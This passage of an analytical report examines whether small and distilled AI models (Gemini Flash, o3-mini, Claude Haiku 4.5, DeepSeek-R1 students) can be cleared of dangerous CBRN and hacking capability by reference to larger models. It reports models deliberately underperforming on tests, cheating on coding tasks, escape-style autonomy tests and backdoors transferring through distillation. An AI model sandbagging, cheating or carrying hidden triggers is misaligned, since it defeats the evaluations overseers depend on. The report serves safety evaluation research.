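This is the best evidence in the series about whether Pro's results cover Flash. If Google had cleared 3.7 Flash by reference to 3.1 Pro, it would have correctly concluded that the model was below the CCL, but it would have missed how close the model had come to that threshold in CBRN. The next clearance depends on an accurate measure of the remaining margin.

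A weakness of the comparison is that Google may have changed its tests or moved the alert threshold between February and August, although the definition of the CBRN CCL was the same in both versions of the framework.

Google can also fairly claim that the safety buffer worked. The reference model was below the alert threshold in February, and six months later a better model had passed that threshold but not the CCL. The result also supports the earlier clearances of 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, because 3.7 Flash outscored 3.6 Flash on nearly every benchmark in its card. If 3.7 Flash was below every CCL, the two earlier models very likely were too.

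Google found that 3.7 Flash had passed the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL but ruled out the "tracked capability level", which is a puzzling combination. Version 3.1 of the framework introduced tracked levels, which Google describes as thresholds for significant harm that falls short of severe. A model that reaches one needs safeguards in proportion to the risk and a review of the remaining risk. Because the tracked level is meant to capture dangers that appear at lower capability, a model should normally reach it before it approaches the CCL.

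The two levels may rest on different attack scenarios, so a model can approach one without reaching the other. But Google also wrote that the model lacked the "actionable depth" to complete its priority scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with experts getting actionable information at every stage. Without an explanation, readers can't treat the alert threshold, tracked level and CCL as points on one scale, or tell how much room was left for the next model.

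### Gemini 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.8 Flash came out about three weeks later, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*. Its own card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), clears it by reference to 3.7 Flash, again because it has no material gains in the framework's domains. This time the reference model is from the same tier and only weeks old, which avoids most of the problems with using 3.1 Pro.

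The margin was thinner, however, because 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both hacking and CBRN weapons, so the safety buffer no longer covered either domain. Google had responded to the same situation in hacking by running extra tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. It mentions no extra tests for 3.8 Flash in either domain, although it advertises improvements in software engineering and agentic work. The unspecified "assessments" behind its conclusion may include some. If they do, a sentence describing them would have made the clearance much more convincing. Otherwise, Google dropped the tests when it had more reason to run them.

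The content-safety tests again show why refusals need to be measured separately. Google found 3.8 Flash similar to 3.7 Flash overall, but its rate of policy violations in the multilingual test was 5.4 percentage points higher.

### Gemini 4

Google assessed the Gemini 4 model Argon directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate assessments for CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and covers independent testing in the first three. Its CBRN chapter also has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, which would make its results a misleading reference for other models.

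In November Google added two models that it promotes partly on cost. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes Hydrogen as a fast model for everyday tasks and agentic workflows. Six days later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis. Argon's results would be a weaker basis for clearing Neon of cyber risk than for clearing Hydrogen, because Google built Neon for difficult programming. In any domain where Argon had reached a CCL, its result couldn't clear either model.

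### Correcting a mistaken clearance

If Google learns that it wrongly cleared a Flash model, it can withdraw the model, restrict access to it or add safeguards. Google lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among its options, and its framework provides for revising risk assessments after release. A thinner safety margin is therefore easier to defend for Gemini than for an open-weight family like Gemma.

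But Google has to notice the mistake first, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack or erase instructions someone has already saved. Flash also reaches many people quickly, because Google put 3.5 Flash into the Gemini app, its search engine's AI Mode and its developer services. Monitoring would probably catch a user who openly asks for help with a weapon sooner than one who spreads a cyberattack over many ordinary-looking programming requests. Programming is also where Flash had moved furthest ahead of the model Google tested.

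## o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5: small models tested on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested a small model directly in 2025, before Google did the same with Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI gave o3-mini a higher risk rating than o1, an older and larger model. Anthropic concluded that it could release Claude Haiku 4.5 with lighter safeguards than the larger Claude models of the time.

### o3-mini's autonomy rating

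OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. Like o1, it is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published eight weeks earlier, rates o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN weapons and Low for model autonomy, which covers the ability to escape the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources. In the card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) again rated persuasion and CBRN weapons Medium. It rated hacking Low and autonomy Medium, making o3-mini the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy.

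o3-mini was a later model and not o1's smaller twin, a description that fits o1-mini better. Its rating therefore doesn't refute the bounding assumption for models that a developer trains together. It does show the danger of treating a small new model as safer than a large old one, which is the comparison Google later made between its newest Flash models and 3.1 Pro.

The rating didn't block the release, because OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to deploy models rated Medium or below. But OpenAI responded by starting to work out how a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or speed up its own development. If OpenAI had carried over o1's rating, it would have made the same release decision but had less reason to prepare for the next model.

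### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI based the Medium rating mainly on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software. o3-mini solved 61% of the problems when it could use an internal set of tools for editing files and debugging. With Agentless, a simpler open-source setup that OpenAI used for its other models, o3-mini solved 39% and o1 solved 48%.

So under equal conditions, o1 scored nine points higher than o3-mini. With 477 problems, that is about 2.8 standard errors by the formula used for gpt-oss, so it probably isn't noise. A developer who compared the two models only with Agentless would have concluded that o1's Low rating covered o3-mini. The 61% came from a slightly different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) than the 39%, but minor differences in training are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

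OpenAI was right to count the higher score, since a threshold concerns the most anyone can get out of a model. But o1 didn't support code execution or file-editing tools, so nobody knows what it would have scored with them. The two autonomy ratings therefore compare a model with good tools to one without them.

Results on the other autonomy tests were mixed. o3-mini beat the o1 models on coding problems from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, and it had the highest success rate on several agentic tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. But o1-preview (an early version of o1) had the highest overall score on the agentic tasks. It also won at least a bronze medal in 37% of 75 machine-learning competitions when given ten attempts at each, over ten percentage points more than o3-mini. o3-mini scored zero at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI suspects this was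 partly because the model kept calling a tool that didn't exist. The zero is therefore poor evidence about its research ability, although OpenAI cited weak results on research tests as the reason the model wasn't rated High.

### Reasoning training and size

The two cards share several tests, with slightly different setups. "Unrestricted" in the table means a version that OpenAI trained to answer harmful requests.

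| Test | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge exam, average of 14 languages | 87.7 | 79.5 |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 59 | 53 |
| BioLP-Bench (finding errors in lab protocols) | 33–34 | about 38 |
| Finding a published virus sequence online, with a browser | 17 | 92 |
| Persuading GPT-4o to hand over money (unrestricted) | 24 | 79 |

o3-mini knew less than o1. It scored lower in every language of the knowledge exam and about 10% worse on specialist questions about radiological and nuclear threats. It did better at using a browser and at manipulating another model in conversation. The money test had 1,000 conversations per model, so chance can't explain the gap, although OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o, which played the victim, between the two cards. As with Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3, persuasion is where the ordering by size looks weakest.

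GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, outscored o3-mini in all 14 languages, but o3-mini did better on the interview questions, solving 92% of the coding problems. Stored knowledge is what a small model most lacks, but it seems to have mattered less than reasoning training for writing code and carrying out plans.

Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation for o3-mini's new rating, because o1 had it too. OpenAI credits "improved coding and research engineering performance" but doesn't separate the effects of newer training, better tools and size. The safest reading is that later training made a small model good enough at multi-step work to benefit from the tools.

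### Why Haiku 4.5 had no clearance to inherit

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 as the small, fast model in its Claude family. Its policy at the time assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), with stricter security measures and safeguards for more dangerous models. In biology, ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon.

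The newest larger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were both under ASL-3, so their results couldn't clear a weaker model. Anthropic could either give Haiku 4.5 the ASL-3 safeguards or show that it didn't need them.

Anthropic chose to test Claude Haiku 4.5. Its *System Card* (2025) describes "rule-out" evaluations, meant to confirm that the model was below the ASL-3 thresholds in biology and autonomy. These were all automated, and Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming. It had sent earlier models to government testers before release, but didn't send Haiku because it didn't consider it a frontier model.

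Anthropic took some care over elicitation. It tested several training snapshots, including some it hadn't trained to refuse, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests. The released version's scores were not significantly different.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | A larger model under ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (lab protocols) | 0.69 | 0.74 | – |
| SeqQA (biological sequences) | 0.66 | 0.68 | – |
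| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 | – |
| FigQA (scientific figures) | 0.49 | 0.40 | – |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 | – |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.85 (Opus 4.1) |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 | – |
| Evading DNA-order screening, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.97 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Evading DNA-order screening, criterion 4 | 0.50 | – | 0.42 (Sonnet 4.5) |
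| Hard SWE-bench problems | 36.6% | 36.7% | – |
| Cybench hacking challenges (of 32) | 15 | 22 | – |

### How strong the clearance was

Much of Anthropic's argument is a comparison of Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May. This resembles an inherited clearance, but Anthropic reports scores for both models in each dangerous domain, while Google's cards for Flash don't include such scores. Anthropic couldn't simply have called Haiku the weaker model, because Haiku was clearly behind in three of the five groups of biology tests but ahead on the first virology task and on part of the screening test.

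Anthropic discounts the first virology result because Haiku did so badly on the second. Each task has two parts, designing a sequence and designing a protocol, and the overall scores match the product of the two, allowing for rounding. On task 2, Haiku scored 0.19 for sequences and 0.87 for protocols, and

0.19 × 0.87 ≈ 0.17.

Multiplying the scores makes sense if an attacker needs both parts, because failing at either one ruins the plan. But the low combined score doesn't show that Haiku slightly outscored Sonnet 4 on protocols in both tasks. Haiku's clearance in this test depends on one weak skill, which an attacker might be able to get from another source.

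The screening result is harder to dismiss. Haiku got the maximum score on three of the five criteria and beat Sonnet 4.5, a model under ASL-3, on the one criterion where models still had much room to improve. Anthropic replies that Haiku didn't pass that criterion reliably. A test that nearly every model passes can't do much to rule out danger, so the case for clearance has to rest on the other tests.

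For autonomy, the threshold was 50% on 45 hard software problems. Haiku scored 36.6%, about 13 points below it, but the standard error from the choice of problems is about seven points, so "well below" slightly overstates the gap. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking.

The evidence as a whole supports ASL-2, particularly because Haiku also scored below Sonnet 4 on all of Anthropic's tests for the higher ASL-4 level. Even a small expert red-teaming exercise in biology, where the results were most mixed, would make the evidence more convincing.

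Testing Haiku directly also revealed differences in behaviour. On coding tasks that Anthropic had picked because earlier models cheated on them, Haiku cheated 6% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 1%. On impossible tasks with no instruction against cheating, Haiku cheated less often than Sonnet 4.5, at 30% compared with 53%. Refusals were similar overall, but Haiku occasionally gave high-level answers to harmful questions about biological and radiological weapons. Its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had refused outright to answer such a question about smallpox.

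### When a new model needs its own assessment

OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for a model derived from a cleared one. OpenAI still assessed its next small reasoning model, o4-mini, alongside the larger o3, which makes it a better precedent than gpt-oss. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in every category.

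Anthropic completely rewrote its rules in February 2026, after Haiku 4.5, and introduced regular "Risk Reports" on all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report includes capability evaluations for every model it covers, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

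Between Risk Reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis of a publicly released model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", but small models will almost never meet that condition, so one could be in use for months before a Risk Report covers it.

This rule works well for finding new dangers, which usually appear first in the strongest model, but it doesn't determine which safeguards a weaker model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models with that ability. It therefore has to test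 a smaller Claude model for the ability or apply the protections anyway, as it did in 2025.

Anthropic sometimes publishes more than the rule requires. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model released in June, states that the model doesn't advance the company's frontier but still reports evaluations of its risks. Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk (the risk from its own harmful behaviour) very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, an increase that comparing capabilities alone would not have revealed.

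### Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Amazon's Ergo

The 2025 results for Haiku 4.5 can't be used to judge its successor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (October 2026) reports a score of 1620 for the new model on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, against 735 for Haiku 4.5. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer the new model's work more than 99% of the time. The larger Sonnet 5.5 scored 1840, and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model from September, scored 1437.

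Scores for office work can't show whether Haiku 5.5 or Luna has crossed a weapons or hacking threshold. Test results from either company's strongest model also can't clear them in domains where that model is itself above a threshold. Mythos 5.1 is above one in biology, and OpenAI's Astra is above one in hacking.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, raises a different problem because its family has no earlier open release to serve as a reference. It is the first open-weight model that Amazon has developed itself. It is also large, with 1.1 trillion parameters according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

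A closed model from another company would be a poor substitute. In figures published by Amazon (2026), Ergo scored 74.2 to Claude Opus 5.5's 71.3 on long software projects, but only 21.3 to Opus's 61.2 on scientific tasks at the command line, so which model is "more capable" depends on the task. Because anyone can download and fine-tune Ergo, a sound clearance would need dangerous-capability tests on Ergo itself, including adversarial fine-tuning like that OpenAI did on gpt-oss-120b.

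### The cost of short tests

Automated tests on a small model are cheap. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 up to 30 attempts at each of 32 hacking challenges, or 960 attempts in all. Suppose each attempt reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists Haiku 4.5's price as $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, so the whole test would cost

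960 × ($2.00 + $0.50) = $2,400.

The same test costs about $240 at the starting prices in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, $0.10 and $0.50, or a little over $300 once adjusted for the newer model splitting text into about 30% more tokens. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower than these customer prices. Staff still have to set up the tests and read the results, but they can reuse most of what they built for the larger models.

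A full assessment costs far more, mainly because it uses experts' time. For o3-mini, OpenAI had seven biologists work with the model over a week. If they worked full time at an assumed $100 an hour, that exercise alone cost $28,000. OpenAI also had ten radiological and nuclear specialists hold 123 conversations with the model and collected 3,000 human ratings in one of its persuasion tests. Uplift trials and outside testing would add to the cost, and they take weeks that a developer may not want to spend on a cheap model.

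The money partly buys protection against missing something. Expert sessions can show whether a model is useful to a person with a real problem, which a multiple-choice score can't. Short tests are also easy to run badly. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. o3-mini scored both 39% and 61% on the same benchmark, which shows how much such choices can matter.

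Even so, a short test of the small model often gives a tighter limit than an inherited result. With e for a model's test score, δ for the testers' shortfall and ε for the most by which S could exceed L, as before, inheriting L's result limits S to

e(L) + δ(L) + ε,

while testing S directly limits it to

e(S) + δ(S).

In the earlier invented example, L scored 45, with a shortfall of 8 and a possible excess of 4, so S could reach 57 against a threshold of 60. If the developer tests S directly, it no longer has to guess ε. If a short test gives S a score of 40 and misses up to 12 points, S could reach only 52. But if the testers rushed and missed 20 points, S could reach 60, and the test wouldn't clear it.

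A developer can estimate the shortfall by running the same short tests on L and comparing the scores with those from L's full assessment. If L scores 8 points lower on the short tests, a margin of 10 points for S is probably too small and a margin of 30 is probably enough. The estimate can still be wrong if the small model has trouble that the large one doesn't, as o3-mini may have had with its imaginary tool, so someone should read a sample of the failed attempts before trusting a low score.

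## DeepSeek-R1: small models distilled from a stronger one

A small model can get much of its ability from another company's large one. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, together with six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion. It made the six by training existing models from two other families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to imitate R1, rather than by building them from R1's weights. Anyone who wants to clear one of these smaller models with another model's test results has to choose between the largest model in its Qwen or Llama family, the model DeepSeek started from, and R1.

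### How distillation works

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. One way to distil a model is to train the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Let x be the text so far and v a possible next token, and let p_T(v|x) and p_S(v|x) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to v. Training lowers the loss

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v|x) log [ p_T(v|x) / p_S(v|x) ],

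averaged over many positions in many texts. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10% as the capital of Australia, while the student gives each 50%. The loss is 0.37, and it falls to zero as the student approaches the teacher's figures. Meta trained Llama 3.2's small models in this way, and Google used distillation for Gemma 3.

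This method needs the teacher's probabilities, and it works best if the two models divide text into the same tokens. The other way is to have the teacher write answers and to train the student on them like any other text, which lowers

−Σ_n log p_S(y_n | x, y_1 … y_{n−1}),

where y_n is the nth token of the teacher's answer to the prompt x. Averaged over enough answers, this loss differs from the first only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so it pulls the student towards the same probabilities. But it needs only the text, so a student can learn from a teacher whose developer has never published any weights.

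### How DeepSeek made its six students

DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 text examples (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). To produce some 600,000 of them, DeepSeek had a version of R1 from partway through its training attempt each reasoning problem several times, and kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took many of them from the training data for its earlier V3 model. Three quarters of all the examples were mathematics or code, and only 1.3% were in the category for other science and engineering.

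The starting models were Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5B and 7B, Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one for two or three passes over the examples. It did not follow this with reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so could raise the scores substantially.

Distilling the small models was cheap. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating the examples at 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, and training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training an 8B model on the set three times would therefore take about 6 × 10^20 operations. An H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 430 hours, for less than $1,000 at $2 an hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a budget at least a thousand times that training cost.

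### Students that overtake larger siblings

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
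| QwQ-32B-Preview (Qwen's own reasoning model) | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (reinforcement learning, no teacher) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek doesn't give the starting models' scores on these tests, but Meta's model cards do for Llama. Llama 3.3 70B scored 77.0 on MATH and 50.5 on GPQA Diamond. The student that DeepSeek made from it scored 94.5 on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and 65.2 on GPQA Diamond. The difference in math was larger for the 8B student, which scored 89.1 on MATH-500, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.9 on MATH.

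That puts the 8B student 15 points above Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 73.8. On GPQA Diamond the two tied at 49.0. Meta and DeepSeek used different prompts, but that can hardly explain a 15-point gap on 500 problems. Meta cleared its 1B and 3B models based on uplift studies of the 405B. Those studies therefore can't be used to clear an 8B model distilled from R1, even though the 405B is fifty times larger.

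The distilled Qwen models support the same conclusion. The 14B model outscored QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model more than twice its size, on all four tests. No single lead is decisive, since AIME has only 30 problems and the gap on GPQA Diamond is under five points, but leading on all four is fairly convincing evidence.

DeepSeek ran a more controlled comparison with Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, which it trained from the same 32B starting model as the distilled version, but with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. It scored 26 points below the distilled version on AIME and 17 below on LiveCodeBench. A tester who adversarially fine-tunes a model with reinforcement learning alone might therefore miss much of what a stronger teacher could bring out. The size of the effect presumably depends on what the model has already learned. For example, a stronger model's solutions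 barely improved hacking by gpt-oss-120b, which had already had extensive reasoning training.

In an outside test of science knowledge, Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* gives the largest student 56% on GPQA Diamond, nine points below DeepSeek's figure and only about five above Meta's score for the model the student started from. The student scored 51% on a mock AIME, a mathematics exam, while a Claude model from October 2024 that did about as well on GPQA Diamond scored 8%. Distillation clearly improved the student's mathematics but may have improved its science only slightly.

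The largest student model was not clearly the best. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* puts the 32B ahead of the 70B on both tests, and in DeepSeek's results the 32B led on AIME and in competitive programming. Someone who treated the six models as a family and tested only the 70B could easily have picked the wrong reference model.

In May 2025 DeepSeek again distilled a stronger model into a smaller one, this time using an updated teacher, R1-0528, and a newer starting model, Qwen3 8B Base. BME's *DeepSeek R1*, a page from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, compares the student with Qwen's own version of the 8B model. The student scored higher on AIME 2024 (86.0 to 76.0) and AIME 2025 (76.3 to 67.3), but slightly lower on GPQA Diamond (61.1 to 62.0). According to DeepSeek's description, reproduced in LM Studio's *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025), the student also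 matched Qwen3-235B in thinking mode on AIME 2024, with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

That last claim is uncertain. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* lists scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis of 65% on AIME and 63.7% on AIME 2025. If both these and Qwen's scores are right, the student hadn't outscored even its 8B sibling.

### Does the teacher set the limit?

R1 outscored all six models distilled from it on every test in the table, and R1-0528 outscored the 8B model later distilled from it. DeepSeek reports that R1-0528 scored 91.4 on AIME 2024 and 87.5 on AIME 2025. The teacher is therefore a much better candidate for the reference model than a larger model in the student's own family.

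For a small student, the teacher's score is a fairly tight upper limit in mathematics and a loose one in science. The 1.5B student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, the correction for guessing used earlier for Gemma implies that the student could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, compared with 62% for R1. DeepSeek published no scores for the students on tests of obscure facts such as SimpleQA, where a large teacher would probably be furthest ahead.

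The limit also holds only if both models get the same elicitation. When the 7B student attempted each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83.3, above R1's 79.8 for a typical single attempt. With the same voting, R1 and the 70B student both scored 86.7.

A student might also surpass its teacher. DeepSeek discarded the teacher's wrong answers, so the students learned from examples that were better than the teacher's average work. The 32B student reached a rating of 1691 in competitive programming, compared with 1687 for the version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples (listed as Dev2), and came within two points of Dev2 on AIME. Only the finished R1, rated 2029 in programming, was clearly ahead. A student may also know things from its own earlier training that the teacher never learned, and anyone can give it the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek left out.

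A teacher's results can cover its own students for a while, but not later small models. By 2026 R1's scores were not much of a limit for small models. *First-step Evaluation Report* gives Qwen3.5-4B 85.7% on AIME 2025 and 76.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 57.7% and 64.3% for R1's 32B student. Qwen3.5-4B also scored higher than the original R1, which got 70.0% and 71.5%, with less than a hundredth of its parameters. The lead over R1 on GPQA Diamond is only about one standard error, but even a tie would have seemed remarkable in January 2025. On Artificial Analysis's overall index in April 2026, the May 2025 student scored 16, just above the median of 15 for open-weight models of similar size.

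### Refusals before and after distillation

R1 was a poor model to learn refusals from. DeepSeek tested it on 1,120 questions without the external filter that the company uses in its own service, and 25.2% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. With jailbreaks added, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 29.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom compared all six distilled models with the chat versions of the models they came from. In one part of their benchmark, models must identify risky content in multiple-choice questions. The other part, which apparently has 463 risky questions, judging by the percentages, measures how often the model declines, how often it responds responsibly and how often it says something harmful.

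| Average of six models | Chat versions | R1 students |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Questions declined | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Responsible responses | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| Harmful responses | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The averages hide large changes in both directions. The 14B Qwen student was almost ten points worse than its chat version at identifying risky content, while the 8B Llama student was seven points better. Harmful responses fell in four of the models. But the 14B and 32B Qwen chat versions had given none, and the corresponding students gave about six and four.

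Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation compromises safety, but these numbers don't establish that. One reason is that harmful responses fell. Another is that, by DeepSeek's account, five of the six students started from base models, which had not had their developers' chat and safety training. The difference between one of these students and a chat version therefore reflects two separate courses of training and doesn't measure what distillation removed. Only Llama 3.3 70B allows a true before-and-after comparison. It got worse at identifying risky content (87.4% to 82.6%), but declined slightly more questions (52.5% to 55.1%) and gave about half as many harmful responses (6.9% to 3.5%).

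For safety clearance, the variation among the students matters more than their average, because nobody could have predicted a student's refusals from those of its chat version, let alone a larger sibling's. Refusals were also easy to change again. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 examples, their average score for identifying risky content rose to 83.1% and harmful responses fell to 1.6%, with little loss in reasoning.

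*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta and Ugarte, 2025) found that 12% of responses to 1,260 test prompts were unsafe for "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)", compared with 1.2% for o3-mini. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the 70B version must be the Llama model distilled from it. Readers who take the title at face value will attribute the distilled model's result to R1 itself. The comparison also doesn't include Llama 3.3 70B, the model before distillation, so it can't show whether distillation made the model less safe.

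### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits from text with no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the results. Then they ask the copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. The copy tends to favour cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7B Qwen model.

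Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to the teacher and student having started from the same weights. When they have, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, on any data, also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with much smaller models and found that starting the teacher and student from the same model matters a great deal but isn't essential. The student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did in 97% of runs when both started from the same Pythia model, 18% when they differed in size and 14% when they had different architectures. In the runs where this happened, the typical effect also fell from 35 percentage points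 with the same starting model to about two with different ones.

R1 and its students came from three different developers, so any subliminal transfer between them was probably slight, and direct imitation of R1's answers must have mattered far more. Subliminal transfer is a greater concern when a developer builds a variant from the same starting model as the teacher.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) can pass to a student in the same way as a harmless taste for cats. Transfer was stronger for a capability that the model already had. These results weaken OpenAI's argument for clearing gpt-oss-safeguard, which relied on the new training data containing no hazardous material. That would be less reassuring if a model with dangerous skills and the same starting weights had written the data.

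Researchers still disagree about the cause of the transfer. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the effects of misaligned teachers from those of the data, and found that the teacher determined the direction of the transfer while the data determined its size. Someone who inspected only the training text would therefore miss the teacher's influence on what the student picks up.

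### Leaving knowledge behind

Distillation can also make a student safer than its teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies "unlearning", which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. The usual methods only suppress that knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

Lee and colleagues first trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so its Korean must have survived in the weights. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic,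 where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

Developers rarely have a teacher model that completely lacks the unwanted ability, so the researchers also suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard methods and distilled the results into fresh students. The students kept the wanted abilities and relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did. A student learns by imitating its teacher, so it can't learn Korean from a teacher that never uses it.

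Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × (suppressed weights) + αβ × (random noise),

where α controls how much of the old model they erase and β scales the noise. More damage made relearning slower and the repair more costly. At its strongest, the method protected about as well as retraining from scratch on filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing.

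They also tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. With α at 0.25 and no noise, the model resisted relearning in both subjects better than it did with suppression alone. But its general knowledge score fell by almost five points on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original model was trained on. The evidence that the method works on real models is therefore promising but limited.

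The models distilled from R1 did not have this protection. DeepSeek started from the existing Qwen and Llama weights without damaging them first, so the students could retain any hazardous knowledge those models had learned, and have better reasoning to apply it.

### Choosing the reference model

The evidence supports using different reference models for different kinds of student. If a student starts from random weights and learns only from one teacher, the teacher is the natural reference. If the teacher's dangerous knowledge has been suppressed, the student may be even safer than the teacher, but the developer should try to retrain that knowledge into the student before relying on this.

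A student that starts from an existing model needs two references, the starting model and the teacher. With e for a measured score in domain d, under the same test and elicitation, a reasonable working estimate is

e(student, d) ≤ max[ e(starting model, d), e(teacher, d) ] + ε.

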